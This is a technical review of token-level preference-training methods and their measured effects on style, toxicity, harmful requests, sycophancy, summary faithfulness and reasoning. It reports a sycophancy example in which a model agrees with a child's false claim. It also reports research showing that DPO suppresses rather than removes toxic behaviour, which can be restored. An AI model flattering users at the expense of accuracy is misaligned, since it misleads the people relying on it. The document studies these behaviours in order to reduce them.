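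TKPO needs only one reference outline in the requested style, rather than a pair of responses. At each position, it gives the model the outline's preceding text with a prompt for the opposite style, and treats the tokens that the model proposes as the rejected ones. If a literary heading begins "A city of" and continues with "ghosts", the model might propose "commuters" or "residents" under the objective prompt. All these words follow the same text, so TKPO avoids TBPO's problem of comparing tokens after the responses have diverged.

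Let $p_t$ be the model's probability for the reference token and $\tilde p_k$ its probability for the $k$th of $K$ rejected tokens. The loss at that position is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TKPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,p_t/\tau}}{e^{\,p_t/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,\tilde p_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ (tau) controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. For level of detail, Li and colleagues recommend 50 rejected tokens and a tau of 0.15. Training adds this loss to the usual SFT loss.

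The formula works like an automatic token weight, concentrating the loss's effect where the two styles call for different words. Where both call for the same word, such as "of", all the rejected tokens may be identical to the reference token. The loss is then log(K + 1) whatever the model predicts, so it has no effect on training at that position.

Li and colleagues also argue that the loss concentrates on rare words, which are harder to learn. Their calculation considers how the loss changes with a token's probability, but training acts on the model's raw scores. This multiplies the gradient on the reference token's own score by $p_t(1 - p_t)$. That factor is 0.25 for a token at 50 per cent and about 0.01 for one at 1 per cent. Most of the direct increase in a rare literary word's score therefore comes from the SFT loss.

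The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 3B on literary and objective outlines. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an outline shares with the reference. Surprise is the average negative log-probability of an outline's tokens under the untrained model. Li and colleagues use it to measure literary quality, on the theory that literary language departs from ordinary usage.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Surprise, literary | Surprise, objective |
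|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 40.6 | 3.58 | 1.89 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 3.89 | 2.10 |
| TDPO | 42.5 | 3.88 | 2.25 |
| TKPO | 43.7 | 4.11 | 1.75 |
| Reference outlines | | 4.01 | 1.81 |

TKPO separated the two styles more clearly than SFT, DPO or TDPO did. Its 3.1-point lead over SFT in ROUGE-1 is a fairer estimate of the gain from the token-level loss than its larger lead over DPO, because SFT alone also beat DPO. Each TKPO training step took 56 per cent as long as a DPO step and used 74 per cent as much memory, mainly because TKPO has no reference model.

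The measure of literary quality is doubtful because nonsense would also surprise the untrained model. A high score may also partly mean that an outline resembles human writing, since professional editors wrote the literary references and GPT-4o wrote the objective ones. Li and colleagues leave expert evaluation to future work.

TKPO discards the rejected tokens after training, much as other methods discard token weights, and the finished model runs at normal speed. Users control the model through the prompt and can choose only among the styles in the training data. They can ask for a literary outline or an objective one, but the method has no setting for a style between the two.

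## Reducing toxic and harmful language

One of the main arguments for token-level training is that a single insult can spoil an otherwise good reply. Christopoulou and colleagues use toxic terms as their example of a preference that depends on specific words. If they are right, training that concentrates on such words should reduce toxic language while changing little else.

The 2024 text of *SparsePO* offers only indirect evidence about reducing toxic language. On dialogues from the HH dataset, its token masks worked best with 60 to 80 per cent of their weights at zero, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for code and summaries. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that this is "possibly" because a toxic term immediately makes a reply dispreferred, but they did not test the idea. They report scores for the dialogue models only on reasoning and instruction-following. Their appendices contain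 no measure of toxicity or harm, and their examples of words the masks kept all come from film reviews.

The sparsity figures fit the explanation poorly. In a reply of 50 tokens, a mask with 60 to 80 per cent zeros still keeps 10 to 20 tokens, far more than a single insult takes up. The dialogue experiments also used an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero regardless of what the words mean. People could test the explanation directly by marking the offensive words in a sample of rejected replies and counting how often the mask keeps them.

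### Scoring toxicity sentence by sentence

Wu and colleagues ran the clearest test of where to apply the penalty, comparing sentence-level with whole-response rewards for detoxification. They trained GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings from the web that GPT-2 tends to continue in problematic ways. The reward came from Perspective, a classifier that scores text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

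The whole-response reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. For the sentence-level reward, they ran the classifier after every sentence and measured the change. If $P(y_{1:j})$ is the score of the first $j$ sentences, the reward for sentence $j$ is

$$r_j = P(y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_{1:j})$$

Suppose the toxicity score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after a second sentence that contains an insult, and 0.6 after a harmless third. The rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, so the insult receives most of the penalty. They add up to −0.6, while the whole-response reward is 0.4. If empty text scores zero, the two totals always differ by 1, so both versions rank finished texts identically. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of placing the reward closer to the harmful text. One weakness is that the model gets a small reward for adding harmless padding after an insult.

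The table gives averages over three training runs. Toxicity is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, and lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 Large) | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence-level reward cut toxicity by 58 per cent with little loss of fluency, while the whole-response reward cut it by 32 per cent. GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer the model during generation, reduced toxicity to 0.154 and 0.136 but more than doubled perplexity.

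This is good evidence that locating toxic content helps, though the experiment scored nothing smaller than a sentence. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, and longer replies might give a different result. As in the film-review test, the same classifier supplied the rewards and the final scores, so the model may also have learned to avoid harmless text that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic.

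### Harmful requests and general preferences

A model can also do harm by helping with a dangerous request, even if its language is civil. Liu and colleagues tested TIS-DPO on this kind of harm with requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections for testing safeguards. They used the classifier Llama Guard to judge whether the models' answers were safe. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

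| Training | LLaMA 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| TDPO | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| PPO | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned scorers | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained scorers | 96.7 | 98.7 |

The weights appear to account for most of the gain. When Liu and colleagues set every weight to 1 on LLaMA 2, the share of safe answers fell from 96.7 to 74.9 per cent, which is almost the same share as with DPO. With random weights, some of them probably negative, it fell to 21 per cent.

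TIS-DPO also did much better than DPO after training on HH, but some of the printed figures look like copying errors. The two versions of TIS-DPO in the table have HH safety scores of 81.4 and 92.6 per cent on both LLaMA 2 and Mistral. On LLaMA 2, the prompted version also matches TDPO on all eight scores other than the win rates. Its safety results on LLaMA 2 are therefore best left aside.

A model that refused everything would also get a perfect safety score. Liu and colleagues partly rule this out, because a reward model rated TIS-DPO's answers to ordinary instructions about as helpful as DPO's. But they did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, so their results would not show needless refusals of that kind.

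The evidence for TBPO concerns general preference more than harm. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, then had two models judge whether its replies to 200 prompts from the HH dataset were better than the replies people had preferred in that dataset.

| Training | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 86.5 | 91.5 |
| DPO | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| TDPO | 90.5 | 90.3 |
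| TIS-DPO | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| TBPO-Q | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| TBPO-A | 96.0 | 98.0 |

Both judges ranked the two versions of TBPO highest, and TBPO's replies were also shorter. However, even the SFT model beat the dataset's replies nearly nine times out of ten, which left little room for improvement. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, TBPO-A led TDPO by 11 prompts. The judges agreed on 90 per cent of individual verdicts but disagreed about whether DPO improved on SFT.

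There is no separate score for harm, so a win may only mean that a reply was more helpful. TIS-DPO led by a wide margin in its own safety tests but was close to SFT here, after training on general preferences, which shows how much the choice of test matters.

### What changes inside the model

None of these tests shows whether a model has lost the ability to write abuse or has just become less likely to do so. Lee, Bai and colleagues investigated this in GPT-2 Medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's internal representation of the text. Some of these vectors make particular words more likely.

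To find the toxic vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal representation, which it did with 94 per cent accuracy. They then picked the 128 vectors that pointed most closely in the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these promoted swear words and insults.

Lee and colleagues used DPO to train a language model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's parameters changed very little, and the vectors that promote toxic language were still there. Small changes throughout the network had made the neurons that control these vectors less active. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic behaviour without removing it, and they were able to bring the behaviour back.

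Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the parameters barely change but dispute that quieter toxic neurons fully explain the fall in toxicity. In the original model, they set only those neurons to their average activations after DPO. This lowered toxicity in GPT-2 Medium from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the toxic neurons accounted for 24 per cent of DPO's reduction. They accounted for 16.5 per cent in Mistral 7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

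The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small changes in activation across the network. Suppose one neuron adds 0.5 to toxicity for each unit of activation, and another subtracts 0.5. Lowering the first neuron's activation from 2 to 1.8 reduces toxicity by 0.1, and so does raising the second's from 1 to 1.2. DPO made many small changes of this kind. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons moved in the direction that reduces toxicity, and the others moved in the direction that increases it.

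When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original model, toxicity fell to 0.139 in GPT-2, lower than with DPO, and to 0.278 in Llama 3.1 8B, slightly higher than DPO's 0.241. They present this as confirmation of their account, but a large combined effect is not very surprising, because they had selected neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity and left out those whose shifts increased it. Their stronger result is that the toxic neurons had little effect by themselves.

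The finding isn't evidence against token weights, because an update from the single word "stupid" can still alter neurons throughout the model. But neither team studied a token-weighted loss, so until someone does, it is safer to assume that token-weighted training also leaves the toxic behaviour in place.

Safety training also seems to mainly change how a model predicts the first few tokens of its output, according to a 2024 paper by Qi and others that Yang and colleagues cite. This may be because the opening of a reply often determines whether the model will refuse or comply. The deciding word may then be an ordinary one, such as "Sure", which a method that looks for offensive words would miss. Testers should also score complete replies, because a reply that starts safely can still become harmful later.

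### Where offensive words are a poor guide

Liu and colleagues give an example of a harmful reply that contains no offensive language, so a penalty based on a list of toxic terms would miss it. A user asks how to use hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught, and the rejected reply politely offers practical suggestions. TIS-DPO gave higher weights to the words that promoted the dangerous plan, though the weights were somewhat noisy.

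The reverse problem arises when a good reply quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Slurs are the most serious case, but the word from the worked pair will do. Suppose the chosen reply is "Calling it a stupid question was unfair". The methods from earlier sections differ in what happens if their scorer marks "stupid" as a bad word:

- TIS-DPO reduces the word's weight to no less than 0.61, so training still makes the word more likely in this context.
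- SePO would probably drop the word from the loss.
- TLCR and Text2Grad can give the word a negative reward, which teaches the model to avoid it even here.

The scorer may also lack the information it needs. TIS-DPO's scoring models and TLCR's discriminator score each word using only the preceding text, so they score "stupid" without the later words "was unfair". T-REG includes the finished answer in its prompt, so its scores could in principle reflect the fact that the answer condemns the insult.

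Condemnation and abuse can easily overlap in the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues list. One vector promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable", which people often use to criticise abuse. Lee and colleagues also derived a direction from the toxic vectors that promotes "girlfriends" along with sexual terms, and they attribute its gendered character to the dataset and the model. Suppressing everything in these directions would also suppress acceptable sentences.

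Dialect creates a similar risk. If speakers of a dialect use a word as a friendly greeting, but the word appeared mainly in insults in the classifier's training data, the classifier will label friendly replies as toxic. Token weights will then concentrate training on that word. More data labelled by the same classifier won't correct the error, so people who speak the dialect need to check a sample of the labels.

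### Sycophancy and TD-DPO

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy, is even harder to detect from individual words. Whether "Yes, that's right" is a good reply depends on whether the user's statement is true. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in Chinese practice dialogues for autistic children, where a therapist should not praise a wrong answer or let the child change the subject. In one example, a child says that excavators have wings, and the model agrees.

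Lai and colleagues argue that sycophancy is often confined to a limited part of a reply. They asked GPT-4o to mark the smallest sycophantic parts of 503 replies, and the marked text covered 43 per cent of a reply on average. This suggests that the sycophantic part is closer to a phrase than a single word, although the replies were short, so the marked text may amount to only a few words.

To build training pairs, they had a language model rewrite replies with as few changes as possible, turning sycophantic replies into good ones and good replies into sycophantic ones. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, which left 912 for training. A text-matching procedure then divided each pair into words that both replies share and words that differ. TD-DPO keeps every weight in the chosen reply at 1. In the rejected reply, it gives the differing words a weight of 2 and the shared words a weight of 0.5.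 In the notation of the weighted margin $m_w$,

$$w_t^+ = 1, \qquad w_t^- = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the token differs} \\ 0.5 & \text{if both replies share it} \end{cases}$$

On 182 test dialogues, with Qwen2.5 7B as the base model, a human expert judged 92.9 per cent of TD-DPO's replies to be free of sycophancy, compared with 87.9 per cent for DPO and 57.1 per cent for SFT. The lead over DPO was only five percentage points, or nine replies, but it was about nine points on each of the two other base models. OTPO, which weights tokens by matching meaning between the preferred and rejected replies, came close on Qwen with 91.2 per cent but did less well on the others.

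TD-DPO also avoids the repetition that DPO introduced. In the excavator example, the DPO model corrected the child but then asked the same question many times. Lai and colleagues found that DPO had made the model less likely to stop where the reference reply ended. They also compared several ways of weighting the shared words. In the table, repetition is the share of repeated four-word sequences, and GPT-4.1 judged sycophancy.

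| Method | Shared words, chosen reply | Shared words, rejected reply | Free of sycophancy (%) | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on chosen reply only | 0.5 | 1 | 80.8 | 5.28 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 86.8 | 4.13 |
| Weights on both replies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90.1 | 1.41 |
| Shared words removed | 0 | 0 | 87.9 | 0.45 |
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 92.3 | 0.33 |

Lai and colleagues explain the pattern by how far each method changes the model's predictions for shared words. The weighting may provide a more specific reason. TD-DPO reduces the weight of shared words only in the rejected reply, so its net effect is to push their probability up. If the end-of-reply marker counts as a shared token, training also makes the model more likely to stop. Weighting only the chosen reply has the opposite effect, and that version repeated itself most. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment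 did not test the end-of-reply marker separately.

The results are also evidence against choosing tokens by probability alone. With ConfPO, which trains on the less predictable tokens, only 69.8 per cent of Qwen's replies were free of sycophancy, according to the expert. The differing words had a lower average probability than the shared words (0.39 compared with 0.61), but ConfPO's selection matched them only slightly better than a random selection of the same size (F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.59). ConfPO can skip a sycophantic "yes" or a habitual insult when the model gives it a high probability.

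TD-DPO depends on pairs that differ by a small edit. When Lai and colleagues dropped that requirement, its score on Qwen fell from 92.3 to 87.9 per cent. All the experiments were offline, and they do not show that the model is suitable for treating children.

### Testing for missed harm and needless avoidance

A single toxicity score can hide a bad trade. Suppose training cuts harmful replies from 20 to 5 per cent but raises needless refusals from 4 to 30 per cent. The toxicity score would record only the improvement. A developer can measure both errors with a fairly small test:

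1. Write matched prompts that use similar words for different purposes. For example, ask the model to insult someone and to explain why an insult is hurtful. Include polite harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the same harmless message in a dialect and in standard language.
2. Generate complete replies with the SFT model, a DPO model and the token-weighted model, using the same sampling settings.
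3. Have people judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Include speakers of any dialect in the test. If a classifier helps with the scoring, it should not be the one that supplied the training labels.
4. Report two rates for each kind of prompt. Missed harm is the share of replies to harmful prompts that contain abuse or dangerous help. Needless avoidance is the share of replies to harmless prompts that refuse, or that dodge a word the answer needs. With 200 replies, a rate of 10 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points.
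5. Compare the log-ratio of an offensive word in an insult with its log-ratio in a sentence that condemns the insult. If "stupid" has −2.0 in the first and −0.1 in the second, the model has learned to tell the two uses apart. If it has −2.0 and −1.8, training has mostly taught the model to avoid the word.

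## Training for better summaries

A good summary agrees with its source, covers the important facts and reads as a coherent whole. When a summary falls short, only its false claims are easy to trace to particular words, and a scorer has to read the source to find them. Suppose the source is this invented news item: "Engineer Dana Reed told the council on Monday that the Elm Street bridge is unsafe. The council will close it to cars in May. Pedestrians may still cross." Here are three summaries of it.

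| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| Complete | Dana Reed says the bridge is unsafe. The council will close it in May, but pedestrians may still cross. |
| Wrong name | Dana Cole says the bridge is unsafe. The council will close it in May, but pedestrians may still cross. |
| Missing fact | Dana Reed says the bridge is unsafe. The council will close it in May. |

In the summary with the wrong name, the error is the token "Cole". The summary with the missing fact contains no false words, but it misleadingly suggests that nobody will be able to cross. It first differs from the complete summary at the full stop after "May", so a token-level method could penalise that full stop. But making the full stop less likely trains the model to keep writing whether or not it has left out anything important.

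A preference pair is better suited to correcting the omission. If the complete summary is the chosen response, training can raise the probability of "but pedestrians may still cross". A method that only penalises bad phrases cannot do this, because the incomplete summary contains no bad phrase to penalise.

Coherence is even harder to assign to individual tokens. If the sentence about the council came first, "it" would refer to nothing, even though every word would still be accurate.

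### SparsePO on Reddit posts

Christopoulou and colleagues tested SparsePO, which learns a mask over tokens, on the Reddit TL;DR dataset. They trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on 40,000 pairs of summaries with human ratings, leaving out pairs in which the summaries differed in length by more than 100 words. For each of 120 posts, they then sampled five summaries at each of four temperatures, from 0.25 to 1.0. Higher temperatures make the model's choice of words more random.

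They compared the models on four automatic metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Words shared with a reference summary, in the same order | Penalises accurate paraphrases |
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to the reference's tokens | May treat one name as a near match for another |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap among the model's own summaries (lower is more varied) | Counts varied mistakes as variety |
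| EDNA | Whether the source supports the summaries, combined with how much they differ in meaning | Merges two qualities and misses omissions |

The bridge example shows how badly ROUGE-L can mislead. ROUGE-L is twice the length of the longest word sequence shared by two texts, gaps allowed, divided by the total number of words in both. With the complete summary as the reference, the summary with the wrong name scores 0.95 and the one with the missing fact scores 0.85. An accurate paraphrase, "From May, cars cannot use a bridge that Dana Reed calls unsafe, though people can walk across", scores 0.17.

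SparsePO scored higher than DPO and TDPO on ROUGE-L and BERTScore at similar levels of self-BLEU, but it did worse on EDNA. The gaps narrowed as the temperature rose, and at 1.0 all the models were about level, so the gain in relevance and the loss on EDNA both apply mainly to summarisers run at low temperatures.

The loss could mean that SparsePO's summaries contained more unsupported claims, or that they differed less in meaning. Their wording was about as varied as the other models', which makes unsupported claims a real concern. SparsePO also used a beta of 0.1, while the other methods used 0.5, and this difference alone might explain part of both the gain and the loss.

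Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that summaries needed masks with only 20 to 40 per cent zeros because correctness in a summary is a less well-defined preference than sentiment. This fits the bridge example, where most words matter because each carries part of a fact.

### TBPO without training on summaries

Nguyen and colleagues used summaries to test whether the benefits of TBPO, which compares responses position by position, carry over to a new task. They trained Llama 3 8B only on UltraFeedback, then had it summarise 200 TL;DR posts. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 served as judges, comparing these summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. Models trained with the two versions of TBPO had the highest length-controlled win rates under both judges, and their summaries were much shorter than those from models trained with other preference methods. The SFT model wrote the longest summaries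 and had a low win rate. The paper plots these results without listing the numbers.

The length control comes from a statistical model of the judges' choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(d + \lambda\, g(\Delta\ell) + u_x\big)$$

Here $d$ is system A's general advantage, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer A's summary is, $g$ limits the effect of extreme differences in length, $\lambda$ sets how much length matters, and $u_x$ allows for differences between posts. The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction when $\Delta\ell$ is zero. If $d$ is 0.2, greater length adds 0.6 and $u_x$ is zero, A's win rate is 69 per cent before the correction and 55 per cent after it.

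The length correction suits chat, where judges may reward padding. But in summarisation, a longer summary may win because it contains a fact the shorter one left out, and the formula removes that advantage too. TBPO's lead therefore doesn't show that its short summaries covered the posts well.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the short summaries as a sign that the model adapted to the task. But TBPO also produced shorter replies on HH dialogues, so it may make models more concise in general. Either way, the result is encouraging for a model trained without TL;DR data. With only 200 posts, however, each raw win rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

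### Good and poor phrases in Text2Grad

Text2Grad turns written critiques into rewards for individual phrases. Wang and colleagues tested it on SLF5K, a set of 5,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries and feedback. All the trained models in the table started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Model or training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training on the task | 0.203 | 0.886 |
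| SFT | 0.195 | 0.875 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.885 |
| PPO | 0.262 | 0.893 |
| Text2Grad, labels without reasoning | 0.275 | 0.898 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 0.902 |

GPT-4o has a lower ROUGE-L score than the small model trained with DPO, but the small model more likely learned to imitate the wording and length of SLF5K's summaries than to summarise better. The comparison between Text2Grad and PPO is fairer because both trained on the same dataset. Text2Grad had the higher ROUGE-L score, and a GPT-4 judge also preferred its summaries. With Mistral 7B, however, its ROUGE-L lead over PPO was only 0.01 (0.24 to 0.23).

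Wang and colleagues tried other ways of placing the rewards. Giving nouns and verbs more reward than the other words in a phrase lowered ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.237, and favouring earlier words lowered it to 0.253. Labelling about 70 per cent of all tokens individually scored 0.196, about the same as SFT. On this evidence, phrases are a better unit than single words for feedback on summaries. Rewards based on people's feedback scored 0.286, so GPT-4o's labels were about as useful as people's feedback.

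The method handles omissions by marking phrases that are less important than something the summary left out. The instructions to GPT-4o count these as poor, along with phrases that are inaccurate, redundant or badly worded. In one example, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", although neither is criticised as false.

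Penalising such phrases may free up space, but the reward doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In the bridge example, "Dana Reed says" could be penalised because the summary leaves out the pedestrians, and the model might learn to drop the name but still not mention the pedestrians.

### Training on hallucinated spans

A hallucination in a summary is a claim that the source does not support. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on such errors. Four models summarised news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked every span that was inconsistent with the source. Summaries with no marked spans became positive examples and the rest became negative ones, for a total of 111,897 examples.

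The errors often covered more text than a wrong name. On SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues, Llama 3.2 1B made errors in 83 per cent of its summaries, and the marked spans covered 43 per cent of the tokens in those summaries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 30 and 23 per cent.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of using the negative examples. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training loss on the marked tokens. Unlikelihood training instead rewards the model for choosing something else. For a marked token with probability $p$, the two losses are

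$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}} = \epsilon \log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\epsilon \log(1 - p)$$

where $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the weight on negative examples. Positive examples get the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of $1 - \epsilon$.

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text when epsilon was too large, while unlikelihood training still worked with epsilon at 0.7. This may be because gradient ascent lowers the token's raw score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, while unlikelihood training lowers it in proportion to $p$. When $p$ is 90 per cent, the push is 0.1 times epsilon for gradient ascent and 0.9 times epsilon for unlikelihood training. When $p$ is 1 per cent, the figures are 0.99 and 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already learned to avoid, and keeps pushing however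 unlikely they become.

Task vector negation, the third method, fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracts the second's. The table shows G-Eval scores on SAMSum, for which GPT-4o rated how well each summary agrees with its source. The SFT models were trained only on the positive examples.

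| Model | SFT | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Unlikelihood training raised GPT-4o's scores for all four models. GPT-4o also labelled the spans in the training data, so the scores could have risen because the models learned to avoid phrases that GPT-4o wrongly penalises. But AlignScore, a separate metric of factual agreement, also rose for every model. Huang and colleagues did not check the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels. They also did not compare their methods with DPO, so the results don't show whether span labels work better than ordinary preference pairs.

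The experiment did not measure omissions, and a model can avoid errors by saying less. In one dialogue, Pam is too busy shopping, cooking and cleaning to collect some balloons, and Robert offers to fetch them if she texts him the address. The SFT model's summary includes Pam's reasons but wrongly has Robert providing the address. After unlikelihood training, the model's summary gets that detail right but leaves out her reasons.

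BARTScore, the third metric in the study, fell in most of the SAMSum comparisons. Huang and colleagues suspect that the drop is a side effect of training models to lower token probabilities, and they draw no conclusions from it. They describe BARTScore as the probability that a separate model assigns to the source given the summary. A summary that leaves out facts makes the source harder to predict, so lower scores could also reflect omissions. The evidence for this is weak, since BARTScore rose slightly on both news datasets after unlikelihood training of the 8B model.

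### Planting errors in good summaries

Developers can also create pairs in which they know where the error is. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, had a language model replace names and other facts in good summaries with false ones and add unsupported material to some sentences. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with ordinary DPO, using the altered summaries as the rejected responses. They scored faithfulness and completeness separately, and used a language model to judge completeness.

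| Model size | Faithfulness, SFT | Faithfulness, DPO | Completeness, SFT | Completeness, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 3B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

DPO improved both scores on the two smallest models, so a model can become more faithful without leaving more out. At 7B it made almost no difference, perhaps because the larger models had little left to improve, or because the planted errors did not resemble the ones they make. Huang and colleagues raise the second problem with synthetic errors in general, so they used models' own mistakes.

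The kind of planted error mattered too. On the 0.5B model, planting only false names and facts gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, slightly below SFT. Altering one sentence as well raised the score to 0.77, but altering half or more of the summary returned it to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues argue that heavy changes teach the model about style instead of accuracy. They do not explain why false names and facts alone failed to help. Likelihood displacement is one possibility, because the two summaries in each such pair are nearly identical.

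The program that inserts the errors could also record which words it changed, giving a developer token labels without extra work. Lakara and colleagues did not try this, but TD-DPO's weights, which emphasise the words that differ between two replies, would be easy to apply to their pairs.

### Measuring errors and omissions separately

To find out whether a summariser has become more accurate or just says less, a developer needs two measurements. Before training, people list the facts that a summary of each test document should contain. Afterwards, they split each model's summaries into single claims and check every claim against the source. A garbled fact should count as an error but not as missing, so that one mistake does not count twice. The bridge summaries would score as follows:

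| Summary | Unsupported claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wrong name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Missing fact | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

Length affects both counts, since a longer summary has more room for facts and for mistakes. The simplest control is to give the SFT, DPO and token-weighted models the same word limit and repeat the test at a second limit. Some models will stop well short of the limit, so it also helps to compare summaries of similar length. A statistical correction like the one in the TBPO test is less suitable because it can remove credit for including more facts.

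The models should run at the temperature planned for real use, since SparsePO's differences disappeared at 1.0. If GPT-4o marked the training spans, people or a different model should check the claims. A judge should rate the coherence of the whole summary separately, and can do so without seeing the source.

If the summaries contain fewer errors but omit more facts at the same word limit, the training data probably penalise false claims without rewarding coverage. Adding pairs in which the rejected summary leaves out an important fact would add a training signal for including such facts.

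## Checking the effect on reasoning, code and structured output

Preference training can make a model more pleasant to talk to but worse at arithmetic. A token-level method that changes only the words that matter should do less of this damage than DPO. Two studies tested this on general benchmarks. Every preference method lowered the average score in one study and raised it in the other.

### SparsePO after dialogue training

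Christopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on the chosen replies in the HH dataset, then trained it with several preference methods. They tested the resulting models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six public benchmarks. Five cover reasoning and knowledge, and the first column of the table gives their average. The sixth, IFEval, checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. It counts twice in the overall average, once scored by instruction and once by prompt.

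| Training | Reasoning and knowledge | IFEval, by instruction | IFEval, by prompt | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.94 | 25.90 | 14.97 | 7.22 |
| DPO | 1.64 | 21.46 | 10.54 | 5.74 |
| TDPO1 | 1.87 | 20.62 | 9.98 | 5.71 |
| TDPO2 | 2.09 | 18.47 | 8.32 | 5.32 |
| MaPO | 1.96 | 22.78 | 12.57 | 6.45 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 1.95 | 22.78 | 11.28 | 6.25 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 2.28 | 22.78 | 12.38 | 6.65 |

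DPO lowered the overall average by 1.48 points. The best version of SparsePO lowered it by 0.57 points, about 60 per cent less. TDPO, which also works token by token, did no better than DPO.

The models that Christopoulou and colleagues trained mostly got worse at following instructions. The two IFEval scores accounted for about 86 per cent of DPO's drop in benchmark scores. On the other five benchmarks, DPO lost 0.3 points and SparsePO with a shared mask gained 0.3. These results give little support to the paper's suggestion that making a model more helpful and harmless sacrifices some reasoning ability.

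Those small differences mean little because the scores are so close to zero. On the leaderboard's scale, a zero on a multiple-choice test means the model did no better than guessing. DPO, both versions of TDPO and all three masked methods scored exactly zero on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SFT scored 0.30 and MaPO scored 0.91, or about three and nine correct answers in a thousand. Scores this low can hardly fall further, so these tests could not have detected much loss of reasoning ability.

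The abstract of the 2024 text also claims gains of "up to 2 percentage points" on reasoning tasks over other preference methods, without specifying the comparison. It may refer to BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, where SparsePO with separate masks scored 4.10 and SimPO, the weakest method, scored 2.10. SparsePO's lead over the strongest rival there is 1.1 points. MaPO beats every rival by 2 points on one of the IFEval scores, but IFEval measures instruction-following. SparsePO leads DPO by 0.9 points on the overall average.

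### TBPO's gains in arithmetic

Nguyen and colleagues trained larger models on UltraFeedback and found improvements almost everywhere. The biggest were on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Nguyen and colleagues report the following percentages of correct answers, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.49 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 34.87 | 74.20 |
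| TDPO | 28.65 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 34.42 | 75.12 |
| TBPO-Q | 39.34 | 78.92 |
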